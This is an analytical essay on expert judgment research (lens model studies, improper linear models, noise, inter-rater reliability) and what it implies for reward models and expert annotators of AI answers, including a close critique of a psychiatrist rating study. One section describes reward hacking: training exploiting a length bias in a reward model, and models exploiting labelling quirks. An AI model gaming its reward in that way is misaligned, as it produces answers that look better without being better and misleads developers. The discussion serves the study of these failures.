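*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) calls R_s "consistency", which is slightly misleading. A judge who used one scale only when another was high would give the same profile the same rating every time and still have an R_s below 1. A low R_s can therefore reflect noise or a policy more complicated than the formula, and C shows whether the judge's departures from the formula were useful.

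### How much do the weights matter?

One reading of Goldberg's result is that experts have good policies but apply them inconsistently. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974 by replacing the judges' weights with random ones. They decided beforehand whether each cue should count for or against the outcome, then drew the size of its weight at random. They built 10,000 formulas this way for each of five datasets. Dawes gives the formulas' average correlations with the outcome in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

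| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

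Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five rows, and random weights beat them in three. The last row is from an experiment in which people learned to estimate the "value" of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had set the values by multiplying these qualities in pairs. Although this rule wasn't a weighted sum, a weighted sum reproduced it almost perfectly.

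In these studies, the judges' particular weights contributed little to the models' success. Most of it came from using relevant cues, giving each the correct sign and adding them up the same way every time. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them. In the MMPI data, Goldberg's rule with five equally weighted scales scored 0.44, while Dawes and Corrigan's equal weights scored 0.34, so the choice of scales seems to have mattered more than fine adjustments to their weights.

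Weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues usually produce similar rankings. If x and y are uncorrelated, x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation between the two sums rises to 0.93 if x and y have a correlation of 0.5, but falls to 0.50 if x and y have a correlation of −0.5, and the choice of weights then becomes important. Some qualities of AI answers, such as completeness and brevity, are negatively correlated, so an annotator who cares twice as much about completeness may rank answers quite differently from one who cares twice as much about brevity.

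### When models of judges succeed

In 1976 Robert Libby seemed to find an exception. He asked 43 bank loan officers to predict, from five financial ratios, which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very skewed distributions, with a few extreme values. When he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. A model of a judge can therefore fail because the cues are poorly scaled, even if the judge's policy is sound.

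Two reviews have pooled the later evidence on this method, which researchers call "bootstrapping". *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers (249 tasks in the version published in 2008). Average achievement was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. The models' advantage was larger when outcomes were predictable, judges were inconsistent, and the experimenter supplied the cues instead of leaving the judge to find them. It was smaller when the judges had more expertise or a chance to learn the task.

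The figure of 0.64 is probably higher than these models would achieve in practice. It is G × R_e calculated on the cases used to fit the models, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that only new cases can test a model. They also assumed that C was zero in the many experiments that did not report it. Most of these were laboratory tasks, where the assumption was reasonable.

C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices, so experts contributed more of the knowledge that a linear formula leaves out. With each group's average values, the lens equation gives the models an advantage of about 0.02 over experts and 0.13 over novices.

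Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found similar figures using a smaller set of more realistic tasks, without feedback or practice. The models' average advantage was 0.07 overall, 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the models may have had no advantage over them. Kaufmann and Wittmann write that the models did better on 42 of the 52 tasks, but the values they list show the models ahead on 35, the judges ahead on 11, and 6 ties.

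The difference between experts and novices is uncertain. After correcting for measurement error in the 44 tasks where this was possible, Kaufmann and Wittmann found that the models' advantage was slightly larger over experts (0.22) than over novices (0.17). Most of the comparisons also compared experts on one task with novices on another. The only study that gave both groups the same tasks had two expert and two student weather forecasters, and the models and forecasters performed equally well.

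### The reward model as a model of its annotators

Fitting a reward model to annotators' choices is Goldberg's method on a much larger scale. It also frees the experts to do other work once the model exists, a practical advantage Goldberg pointed out.

But most reward models learn from many annotators. The nearest equivalent in Goldberg's data is the formula he fitted to the average ratings of all 29 judges. It scored 0.33, better than the typical judge (0.28) but slightly worse than the averaged ratings (0.35). Averaging had already removed much of the noise, and the formula left out some of what the judges knew. By analogy, a good reward model might beat a single annotator but not a large panel.

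Most AI answers can't be checked against anything like a hospital diagnosis, so researchers usually test a reward model by how well it predicts new human labels. The natural comparison is how well people predict each other's labels, and in early work they did not do this very well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the best of four texts and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the comparisons in one task and 46% in another.

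*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which used pairs instead of sets of four, reports that labellers agreed with each other on 72% to 73% of comparisons. That project's larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from a model trained only on examples, according to figures reproduced in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time.

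So the summary reward model predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would have. A model that always picked the more popular answer could do better than the 73% rate at which labellers agreed with each other. Suppose that in every pair 84% of labellers prefer the same answer. Two labellers then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), while a model that always picks the favourite matches 84% of individual labels. At the other extreme, labellers might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two labellers would again agree 73% of the time, but no model could predict more than 73% of the labels. The ceiling therefore lies between 73% and 84%. The reward model's 69.7% was below this range, so it had not captured everything that the labellers had in common.

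Later comparisons have had mixed results. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. The better one picked that winner in 72% to 88% of pairs, depending on the subject, and the other in 57% to 71%. Both did best on mathematics. Without a figure for human agreement on the same pairs, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error was avoidable.

Some reward model error is clearly avoidable in other tests. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took 50 items that its ten best reward models most often got wrong in RewardBench, a standard test. Three senior PhD students in computer science judged each item, and their majority vote matched the official label 98% of the time. *IsoVRBench* (2026) found something similar for video. People scored between 84% and 100% on each type of comparison and beat the best of nine reward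 models on all of them, though some of the margins were small and each margin rested on only 45 pairs.

Goldberg's models usually matched or beat the people they imitated, whereas these reward models did worse than people. The tests aren't equivalent, because the people compared with the reward models had not supplied the models' training labels. Still, there are good reasons why a reward model might lack the advantages of Goldberg's formulas.

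### Where the comparison fails

Fitting a model to judges' decisions removes their random errors but not a bias they share. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* supports Shen and colleagues' finding that reward models tolerate random errors. Leaving out workers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model, and keeping even low-confidence labels was better than dropping them. But Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the evidence, a model of them will reproduce it.

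Suppose that the quality of an answer depends only on its accuracy, but annotators' ratings follow the formula 0.8 × accuracy + 0.6 × length, plus some noise. Accuracy and length are uncorrelated and measured on the same scale. G is then 0.8, and R_e is 1 because accuracy completely determines quality. Let R_s be 0.8. An annotator's achievement is then 0.64, while the model's is 0.80 with enough labels. The model therefore outperforms each of its annotators, but raising its achievement above 0.80 would require annotators who give less weight to length.

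A neural network can also acquire biases that its annotators don't have. Goldberg's formulas could use only 11 scales, which psychologists had designed to measure something relevant, whereas a reward model finds its own cues in the text. If thorough answers in the training data also tend to be long, length will predict the labels even if no annotator cares about it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists length among the known biases of language models that grade other models' answers, along with the order of the answers and a preference for their own writing. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker graders may accept very long wrong answers as correct. Both papers discuss models instructed to grade answers, not reward models fitted to preference pairs, but the two kinds of model share much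 of their design.

This flexibility also helps, because a network can learn that one dangerous error outweighs any amount of good writing, and a weighted sum can't. The network can therefore keep some of the expert knowledge that Goldberg's formulas lost. But it can learn only what it can detect in the prompt and the answer, so expert labels help least when it can't detect the expert's reasons. A pharmacist who marks down the confident answer about ibuprofen is using a fact about lisinopril. If the underlying language model has learned that fact, the reward model can connect it with the label and apply it to other answers. If not, the label will look like noise, and the reward model may learn the pharmacist's taste in prose instead of the pharmacology.

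The third difference is that, after the reward model is fitted, reinforcement learning changes the language model's answers to raise their reward. Goldberg's patients did not change their questionnaires to get a higher score from his formula. In the example with accuracy and length, an answer gains 0.8 points for each unit of accuracy and 0.6 for each unit of length. Length is much easier to add, so training may produce long answers that are no more accurate. The reward model's correlation of 0.80 with quality held for the answers that annotators had labelled, and need not hold for these longer ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned in 2019 that its models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that having the same labellers test the result would not show whether their judgments captured what mattered.

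For this reason, accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only the language model's own current answers, which may differ greatly from those in the test. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested reward models on extremely unfamiliar material by comparing their rankings of a wide range of things with rankings by users of a public voting site. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29, meaning that a reward model and the public ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. The public ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it well above that. Some disagreement was likely because the voters could see pictures and were not the models' annotators, but the reward models also disagreed with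 one another.

In a more ordinary example, from the summary project, the larger reward model's agreement with labellers fell from 69.7% to 62.3% when the summaries came from a model trained with human feedback. Training may have moved the summaries away from the kind the reward model had learned to judge. Alternatively, the newer summaries may have been closer to each other in quality, in which case people would also have agreed less with each other about them.

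## When does experience make someone a better judge?

Mental health clinicians become only slightly more accurate with experience. Spengler and colleagues (2009) pooled research from 1970 to 1996 on the judgments of 4,607 clinicians and found an effect of d = 0.12. *Experience in Clinical Judgment* (2014), a conference poster, added 6,685 clinicians from research published between 1997 and 2010 and found 0.16. Spengler and Pilipis (2015) put the effect at about 0.15, according to a university lecture, *Evidence-based decision making* (Mata, 2026).

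Here d is the gap in average accuracy between more and less experienced clinicians, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, a d of 0.15 would mean that more experienced clinicians were 1.5 points more accurate on average. If accuracy is normally distributed, a randomly chosen more experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen less experienced one about 54% of the time. The poster's confidence interval for d, 0.05 to 0.26, corresponds to a range of 51% to 57%.

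Most of these studies compared people who all had some training, so the small effect doesn't mean a crowdworker would match a psychiatrist. One study in the 2009 review compared very experienced clinicians with people who had no clinical experience, and its effect was 1.71. But Mata reports that Spengler and Pilipis found no significant differences even when they compared extreme groups such as novices and experts, and trainees matched experienced psychologists in Goldberg's study of personality profiles. Researchers also define "experience" in many ways, which makes the average hard to interpret.

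In some other jobs, experience matters far more. *A comparison of perceptual-cognitive skills in expert and non-expert sports officials* pooled ten studies and found an effect size of 1.09 for decision accuracy. By the same calculation, an expert official would be more accurate than a non-expert about 78% of the time. A referee can check a decision against a replay a minute later, whereas a psychologist who predicts how a patient will be doing next year may never learn whether the prediction was right.

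### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman is known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to map their disagreement about when to trust professional intuition and found that they mostly agreed.

Klein and Kahneman had very different early experiences with expert judgment. Klein found that fire commanders usually considered only one plan. It came to mind because the scene resembled earlier fires, and they checked it by imagining how it would play out. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt certain of his judgments.

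Both men accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern learned earlier. This can work only under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning that what the judge can observe has a stable relationship with the outcome.
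- The judge has had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Infections have early signs, and a nurse who suspects one soon learns whether the baby had it. Long-range political forecasters meet neither. In Philip Tetlock's study of such forecasts, highly educated specialists did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. But an environment can be regular without being certain. In poker, good bets often lose, but a skilled player makes better bets than a beginner.

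People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he examined patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected the patients he had picked out.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, later found a correlation of about 0.15 between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy, so confidence accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in accuracy. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that formulas beat people when cues are weak, because a formula can detect a faint regularity and apply it every time. Formulas also do well in very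 predictable tasks where people fail only when their attention lapses.

Kahneman and Klein continued to disagree about how often professionals have compelling intuitions without the skill to back them up. Kahneman tended to see resistance to formulas as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the formulas. Researchers in Klein's tradition compare professionals with the best people in their field, and those in Kahneman's compare them with the best possible use of the evidence, so an expert can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. A developer deciding whom to hire needs to compare experts with generalists, and an expert who is less accurate than a formula may still be more accurate than a generalist.

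Expertise also varies between tasks within a field, and Kahneman and Klein call such expertise "fractionated". A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a cardiologist might be good at judging the accuracy of an AI answer about heart drugs but not whether its tone would reassure a patient.

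### Strong and weak fields

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists mostly studied experts in static subjects, such as physics.

Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were good at some parts of their work and not others. The fields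 where experts did well tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and material that stays the same while the expert examines it.

Much of the evidence that followed Meehl's book comes from occupations on the weak list, including psychologists, admissions committees and people who select staff, so it is a poor guide to how well a chemist would judge an answer about chemistry. But even favourable conditions don't guarantee that experts will beat a formula. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that weather forecasters predicted temperature and rainfall very accurately and agreed closely with one another, yet did only about as well as a linear regression. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters.

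### Scoring judges without an answer key

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index is an attempt to score judges when there are no known right answers. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, explain that a good judge must do two things, which are to respond differently to different cases and to respond similarly when the same case comes up again. The index divides the first by the second:

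$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}} = \frac{MS_{\text{between cases}}}{MS_{\text{within cases}}}$$

MS stands for "mean square", a measure of variation. In an invented example, three annotators each give four answers a score out of ten, then score them again a month later. The answers run from A, the worst, to D, the best.

| Answer | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
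| A | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 9, 8 |
| B | 4, 5 | 6, 3 | 7, 6 |
| C | 6, 7 | 5, 8 | 5, 4 |
| D | 8, 9 | 10, 7 | 3, 2 |
| Discrimination | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Inconsistency | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| CWS index | 26.7 | 3.0 | 26.7 |

Anna's average ratings for the four answers are 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5. Their squared distances from her overall average of 5.5 add up to 20. Doubling this because she rated each answer twice, then dividing by 3 (one less than the number of answers), gives 13.3. Each of her eight ratings is 0.5 away from her average for that answer, so those squared distances add up to 2. Dividing by 4, the number of answers, gives 0.5. Ben has the same averages, but his repeat ratings of the same answer vary more, so his score is much lower.

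Carl puts the answers in exactly the wrong order, perhaps because he likes long answers and the worst one here is the longest. He scores as well as Anna because the formula doesn't take into account which answers are good. The index carries the same information as an intraclass correlation between a judge's first and second ratings, which is 0.93 for Anna and Carl and 0.50 for Ben. A good judge will score highly, but Weiss and colleagues accept that a judge who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can too, so a high score doesn't prove that someone is a good judge.

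The CWS index was tested on two tasks with known right answers. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the ranking by CWS had a correlation of 0.46 with the ranking by accuracy. For 12 golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68. A simpler measure, how close each person came to the group's average response, did better on both tasks, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89, but it depends on the group being roughly right.

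In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. In the first of two studies, the three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly. Either flying experience hadn't improved this kind of judgment or the index failed to detect the improvement.

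The index is still an easy way to find annotators like Ben, since a developer could show people some pairs again after enough time for them to forget their first answers. To find annotators like Carl, the developer would need some pairs with a known answer.

### Five labelling tasks

Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that experience should help much more with some kinds of preference label than with others.

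| Task | Are there valid cues? | Do experts get prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof | Yes: each step either follows or doesn't | Often, from a counterexample or a colleague |
| Reviewing code that has tests | Yes for whether it works, less so for whether it will be easy to maintain | Within seconds from the tests, but after months or years for maintenance |
| Judging a diagnosis | For some conditions | When a scan, biopsy or later illness settles the matter |
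| Judging a reply to a person in distress | Probably, but weak ones | Rarely |
| Judging fiction | Only once someone decides what counts as good | Slowly, from sales and reviews |

Mathematicians are on Shanteau's strong list, and checking a proof meets both conditions well. Reviewing code comes close to meeting them, but tests check only what their author thought to include, and the reviewer has to judge the rest. Experience may not help much with some of these judgments. Viristar's *Does Experience Influence Judgment?*, an article on outdoor leadership, cites a 2002 study in which very experienced software maintainers had major unexpected problems as often as inexperienced ones. This account is second-hand, and the experienced maintainers may have had harder jobs.

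Whether experience improves diagnosis depends on the condition. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* describes one study in which first-year trainees read heart traces with 73.3% accuracy and experts with 93.3%. But *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* found that clinicians with less than a year's practice correctly diagnosed suspicious marks on the face 47.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for those with more than eight years. Some of these marks look very alike, and a doctor who sends a patient home without a biopsy may never learn of a mistake. A medical licence is therefore a poor guide to how well its holder will judge a particular kind of diagnosis.

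The closest evidence on judging replies to someone in distress comes from psychotherapy, and it is discouraging. Chow, a psychotherapy researcher, cites work by Simon Goldberg and colleagues in which therapists' results declined slightly, on average, as they gained experience. *Expertise in Clinical Psychology* (Vollmer, Spada and colleagues, 2013) tested 100 people, from new students to therapists with more than ten years' experience. Knowledge and skill at diagnosis and treatment planning rose with training level up to postgraduate trainees, but were lower among the experienced therapists. The study compared different people at one time, so the experienced therapists may have been trained differently. An annotator who picks the kinder of two replies never learns what the person did next, while therapists at least see their clients again.

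It is hard to define a correct judgment of fiction, because the standard depends on what the developer wants. An editor may have read ten thousand manuscripts and seen how some of them sold. But if the developer wants stories that ordinary readers enjoy, the standard is what readers choose, and the editor is only predicting that. If the goal is stories that editors admire, editors are right by definition.

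Labelling doesn't necessarily give annotators the feedback they need to become better judges. An annotator may judge thousands of pairs of responses and learn only whether a reviewer or the majority agreed. This feedback is prompt and clear, but it doesn't show whether the judgments were correct, and it may mainly teach the annotator to predict other annotators' choices.

### Spotting an error and weighing an answer

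A pharmacist can learn from a textbook that ibuprofen may weaken the effect of lisinopril, without any practice judging AI answers. Weighing that fact against an answer's style is a different skill, which pharmacy training may not improve.

Experts seem to notice more. Klein's colleagues interviewed neonatal nurses who could detect infections before blood tests did, though the nurses couldn't at first say how. The interviews identified a range of warning signs, including some missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers turned them into a training programme for new nurses. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated correct clinical information higher than incorrect information, with little evidence that years in practice mattered, although some of the groups were very small. *Are Clinicians Better Than Lay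 Judges at Recalling Case Details?* found that clinicians remembered more of a case than lay people did, but when the details of the case were inconsistent, they also recalled more things that weren't in it.

There is less reason to trust how experts weigh what they notice. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, found that experts gave more weight than novices to the most pathological information about a patient, which he attributed to their socialisation into the profession. Brauer et al. (2004) found that experts whose work involves giving overall verdicts rate things more extremely than experts who mostly explain features to others. So the strength of a "much better" rating may partly reflect the annotator's usual job.

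Experience can improve overall verdicts when there is a right answer to learn from. Ear specialists, unlike most annotators, can often find out whether they were right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, senior trainees identified four secondary conditions, such as a fungal infection, about as well as professors did. On the main diagnosis, the professors were right 78.7% of the time and the senior trainees 65.0%. The secondary conditions may have been too easy to separate the two groups, since both scored at least 87% on each. But the result is a reason not to assume that experts are better only at picking out details.

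## How far do experts agree when they judge model answers?

Clinicians disagree about patients as well as about AI answers. In the field trials of DSM-5, the fifth edition of the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, two clinicians interviewed the same patient at different times. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites kappas from 0.20 to 0.78 for their agreement, depending on the diagnosis. A few diagnoses scored lower, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) puts the bottom of the range below 0.20. According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, critics faulted the trials for the kappa of only 0.28 for major depression.

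These clinicians had written criteria and could question the patient, so they had more to base a judgment on than someone who rates an AI's reply to a stranger. Experts disagree outside psychiatry too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies were concordant 75% of the time overall, but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category between normal tissue and cancer.

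### Level, pattern and occasion

In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide disagreement between judges into parts. *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies their terms to how radiation oncologists outline the area of the body to be treated.

- *Level noise* is a difference in strictness. One oncologist draws larger outlines than another for every patient.
- *Pattern noise* is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases. One oncologist draws larger outlines for some kinds of tumour and smaller ones for others, while a colleague does the reverse.
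- *Occasion noise* is variation within one person. An oncologist who is tired or rushed draws a different outline for the same scan.

The total is

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

where occasion noise counts as part of pattern noise. To separate the two, researchers must ask each person to judge some cases twice, which they seldom do. In one study that did, pathologists who saw the same atypia slide again gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time, according to Borgohain and Mariathas.

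If experts differ only in strictness, a developer can put their ratings on a common scale. Occasion noise, the variation in one person's ratings of the same case, shrinks when that person rates the case again and the ratings are averaged. But if experts consistently favor different answers, they may disagree about what makes an answer good, and relabelling by the same people will not remove that disagreement.

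### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, each designed to elicit one of ten mistakes from a model, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or punishing behaviour caused by ADHD. The messages for each mistake covered three degrees of severity and three of directness. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message.

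Three certified psychiatrists, with 4 to 13 years' experience, rated all 360 answers without knowing which model had written them. They scored each answer on eight factors, using five-point scales with a written description of every point. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice answers and discussing their disagreements.

The table shows each psychiatrist's average rating, the intraclass correlation for a single rater (ICC) and Krippendorff's alpha.

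| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
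| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

All eight factors have an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by a common guideline. Even the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three ratings of an answer lay, on average, from their mean. This distance was marginally larger for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) than for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), although the researchers stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. The distance was smallest for ADHD, at 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but not large. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give a distance of 0.44, and ratings of 3,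 4 and 5 give 0.67, so the typical answer in every category had ratings within a point or two of each other.

After the ratings, each psychiatrist gave a 45-to-60-minute interview. Rater A looked for danger first and generally passed an answer that avoided it. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive someone away. Rater C wanted answers to take account of culture and state the limits of AI explicitly. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible philosophies of care, and that an average of their ratings represents nobody's view. They doubt that more calibration would help, and recommend preserving such disagreement instead of averaging it.

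### Strictness or opposite opinions?

Jafari and colleagues' main example is the boundaries factor, which covers whether an answer is clear about the model's limits and when to see a professional. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), while Rater A's ratings were spread over 3, 4 and 5. The researchers take the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored an answer high, the others systematically scored it low.

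Alpha can be negative simply because some raters are stricter than others, even if no raters rank the answers in opposite orders. Suppose that two raters give every answer a 4 and a third gives every answer a 2. None of them ranks any answer above another. The average squared difference between two raters on the same answer is 2.67, compared with about 1.78 between two ratings drawn at random from a pool of all the ratings. Alpha is then 1 − 2.67/1.78, or about −0.5.

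The ICC for boundaries supports this reading. It is low but positive, with a confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.123, and this kind of ICC can be positive only if the raters' scores tend, on average, to rise and fall together. It is also the "absolute agreement" version, which is lower when some raters are stricter than others. A rough calculation from the published averages and the spread of scores suggests that the "consistency" version would be between 0.2 and 0.3. That is still poor, but it would mean that the raters agree weakly about which answers are better rather than holding opposite opinions.

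Jafari and colleagues also point out that Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Rater A gave a 4. This adds little, since Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers. Rater C's lack of variation also helps explain why their scores for empathy and boundaries were almost uncorrelated (0.05), compared with 0.90 for Rater B.

Some of the disagreement may have been about the wording of the scale. A 4 for boundaries requires a "clear role statement", and a 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. In the interview, Rater C reported giving high marks only when the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which is a fairly literal reading of the scale. Rater A thought it enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not pretend to be therapy. All three psychiatrists could probably have agreed on whether an answer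 contained such a reminder. Clearer wording would not have settled everything, though, because they might still have disagreed about how much the reminder should count.

Jafari and colleagues may also have misinterpreted the harm scores. On the scales in their appendix, a higher score means less harm. For severity, 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm, and the psychiatrists saw these descriptions beside each answer. In discussing the results, however, Jafari and colleagues treat a higher score as meaning more harm, and infer that Rater C found the answers both more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. If the psychiatrists followed the descriptions, Rater C's average harm scores of 4.73 and 4.78 were the most favourable of the three. Rater C then thought the answers almost harmless but poor as support, which is also a coherent view.

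Differences in strictness don't explain all the low figures. On active listening, the three raters' averages differ by at most 0.40, yet the ICC is only 0.295. Most scores were close to 4, so part of the reason may be that the answers were too alike, which lowers any ICC. The rest is pattern noise and occasion noise, in unknown proportions because nobody rated the same answer twice. The interviews suggest stable differences of opinion, but the psychiatrists were explaining ratings they had already made, and such explanations can make decisions seem more consistent than they were. Each philosophy was also represented by only one rater, so the study can't show whether another culturally minded psychiatrist would have rated like Rater C. Jafari and colleagues accept most of these limits and call their result an "existence proof" that needs repeating with other panels.

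### What a comparison cancels out

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, which remove differences in how strictly annotators mark. Suppose three doctors mark two answers, A and B, out of ten. Dr Lee gives A an 8 and B a 6, Dr Patel gives them a 5 and a 3, and Dr Novak gives them a 6 and an 8. Lee and Patel are three points apart on both answers, but both prefer A, so they would give the same preference label. Novak's marks have the same average as Lee's, but Novak prefers B and would give the opposite label.

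In symbols, let rater j's score for answer i be

$$x_{ij} = q_i + l_j + p_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where q is the quality that raters on average see in the answer, l is the rater's leniency, p is the rater's particular response to that answer, and e is occasion noise. The difference between the rater's scores for A and B is

$$x_{Aj} - x_{Bj} = (q_A - q_B) + (p_{Aj} - p_{Bj}) + (e_{Aj} - e_{Bj})$$

Leniency cancels out because it is the same in both scores, but the pattern and occasion terms remain. So if the psychiatrists had chosen between answers to the same message, Rater C's habit of giving a 2 for boundaries would have mattered only in the few pairs where only one answer had the disclaimer. Jafari and colleagues have released their data, which include four answers to each of 90 messages. A researcher could convert each psychiatrist's ratings into up to 540 comparisons and measure how much disagreement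 remains.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares ratings with pairwise comparisons for judging aesthetic quality. When annotators rated items one at a time, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The rank correlation between each annotator and the group was 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings and 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs, so agreement was higher with pairs but still incomplete. An annotator's strictness doesn't affect rank correlation, so it can't explain the improvement. Perhaps small differences are easier to see side by side.

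Experts also compared pairs of replies on sensitive subjects in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026). Three experts for each online community judged whether a model's reply or one posted by a member was more relevant and authentic. Alpha was 0.42 to 0.46 for three eating disorder communities and 0.51 for a Russian-language forum about war. These figures are well above the psychiatrists', but the task was probably easier because the model was small by current standards and its replies may have been easy to tell from a real member's.

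### Empathy, medicine and office work

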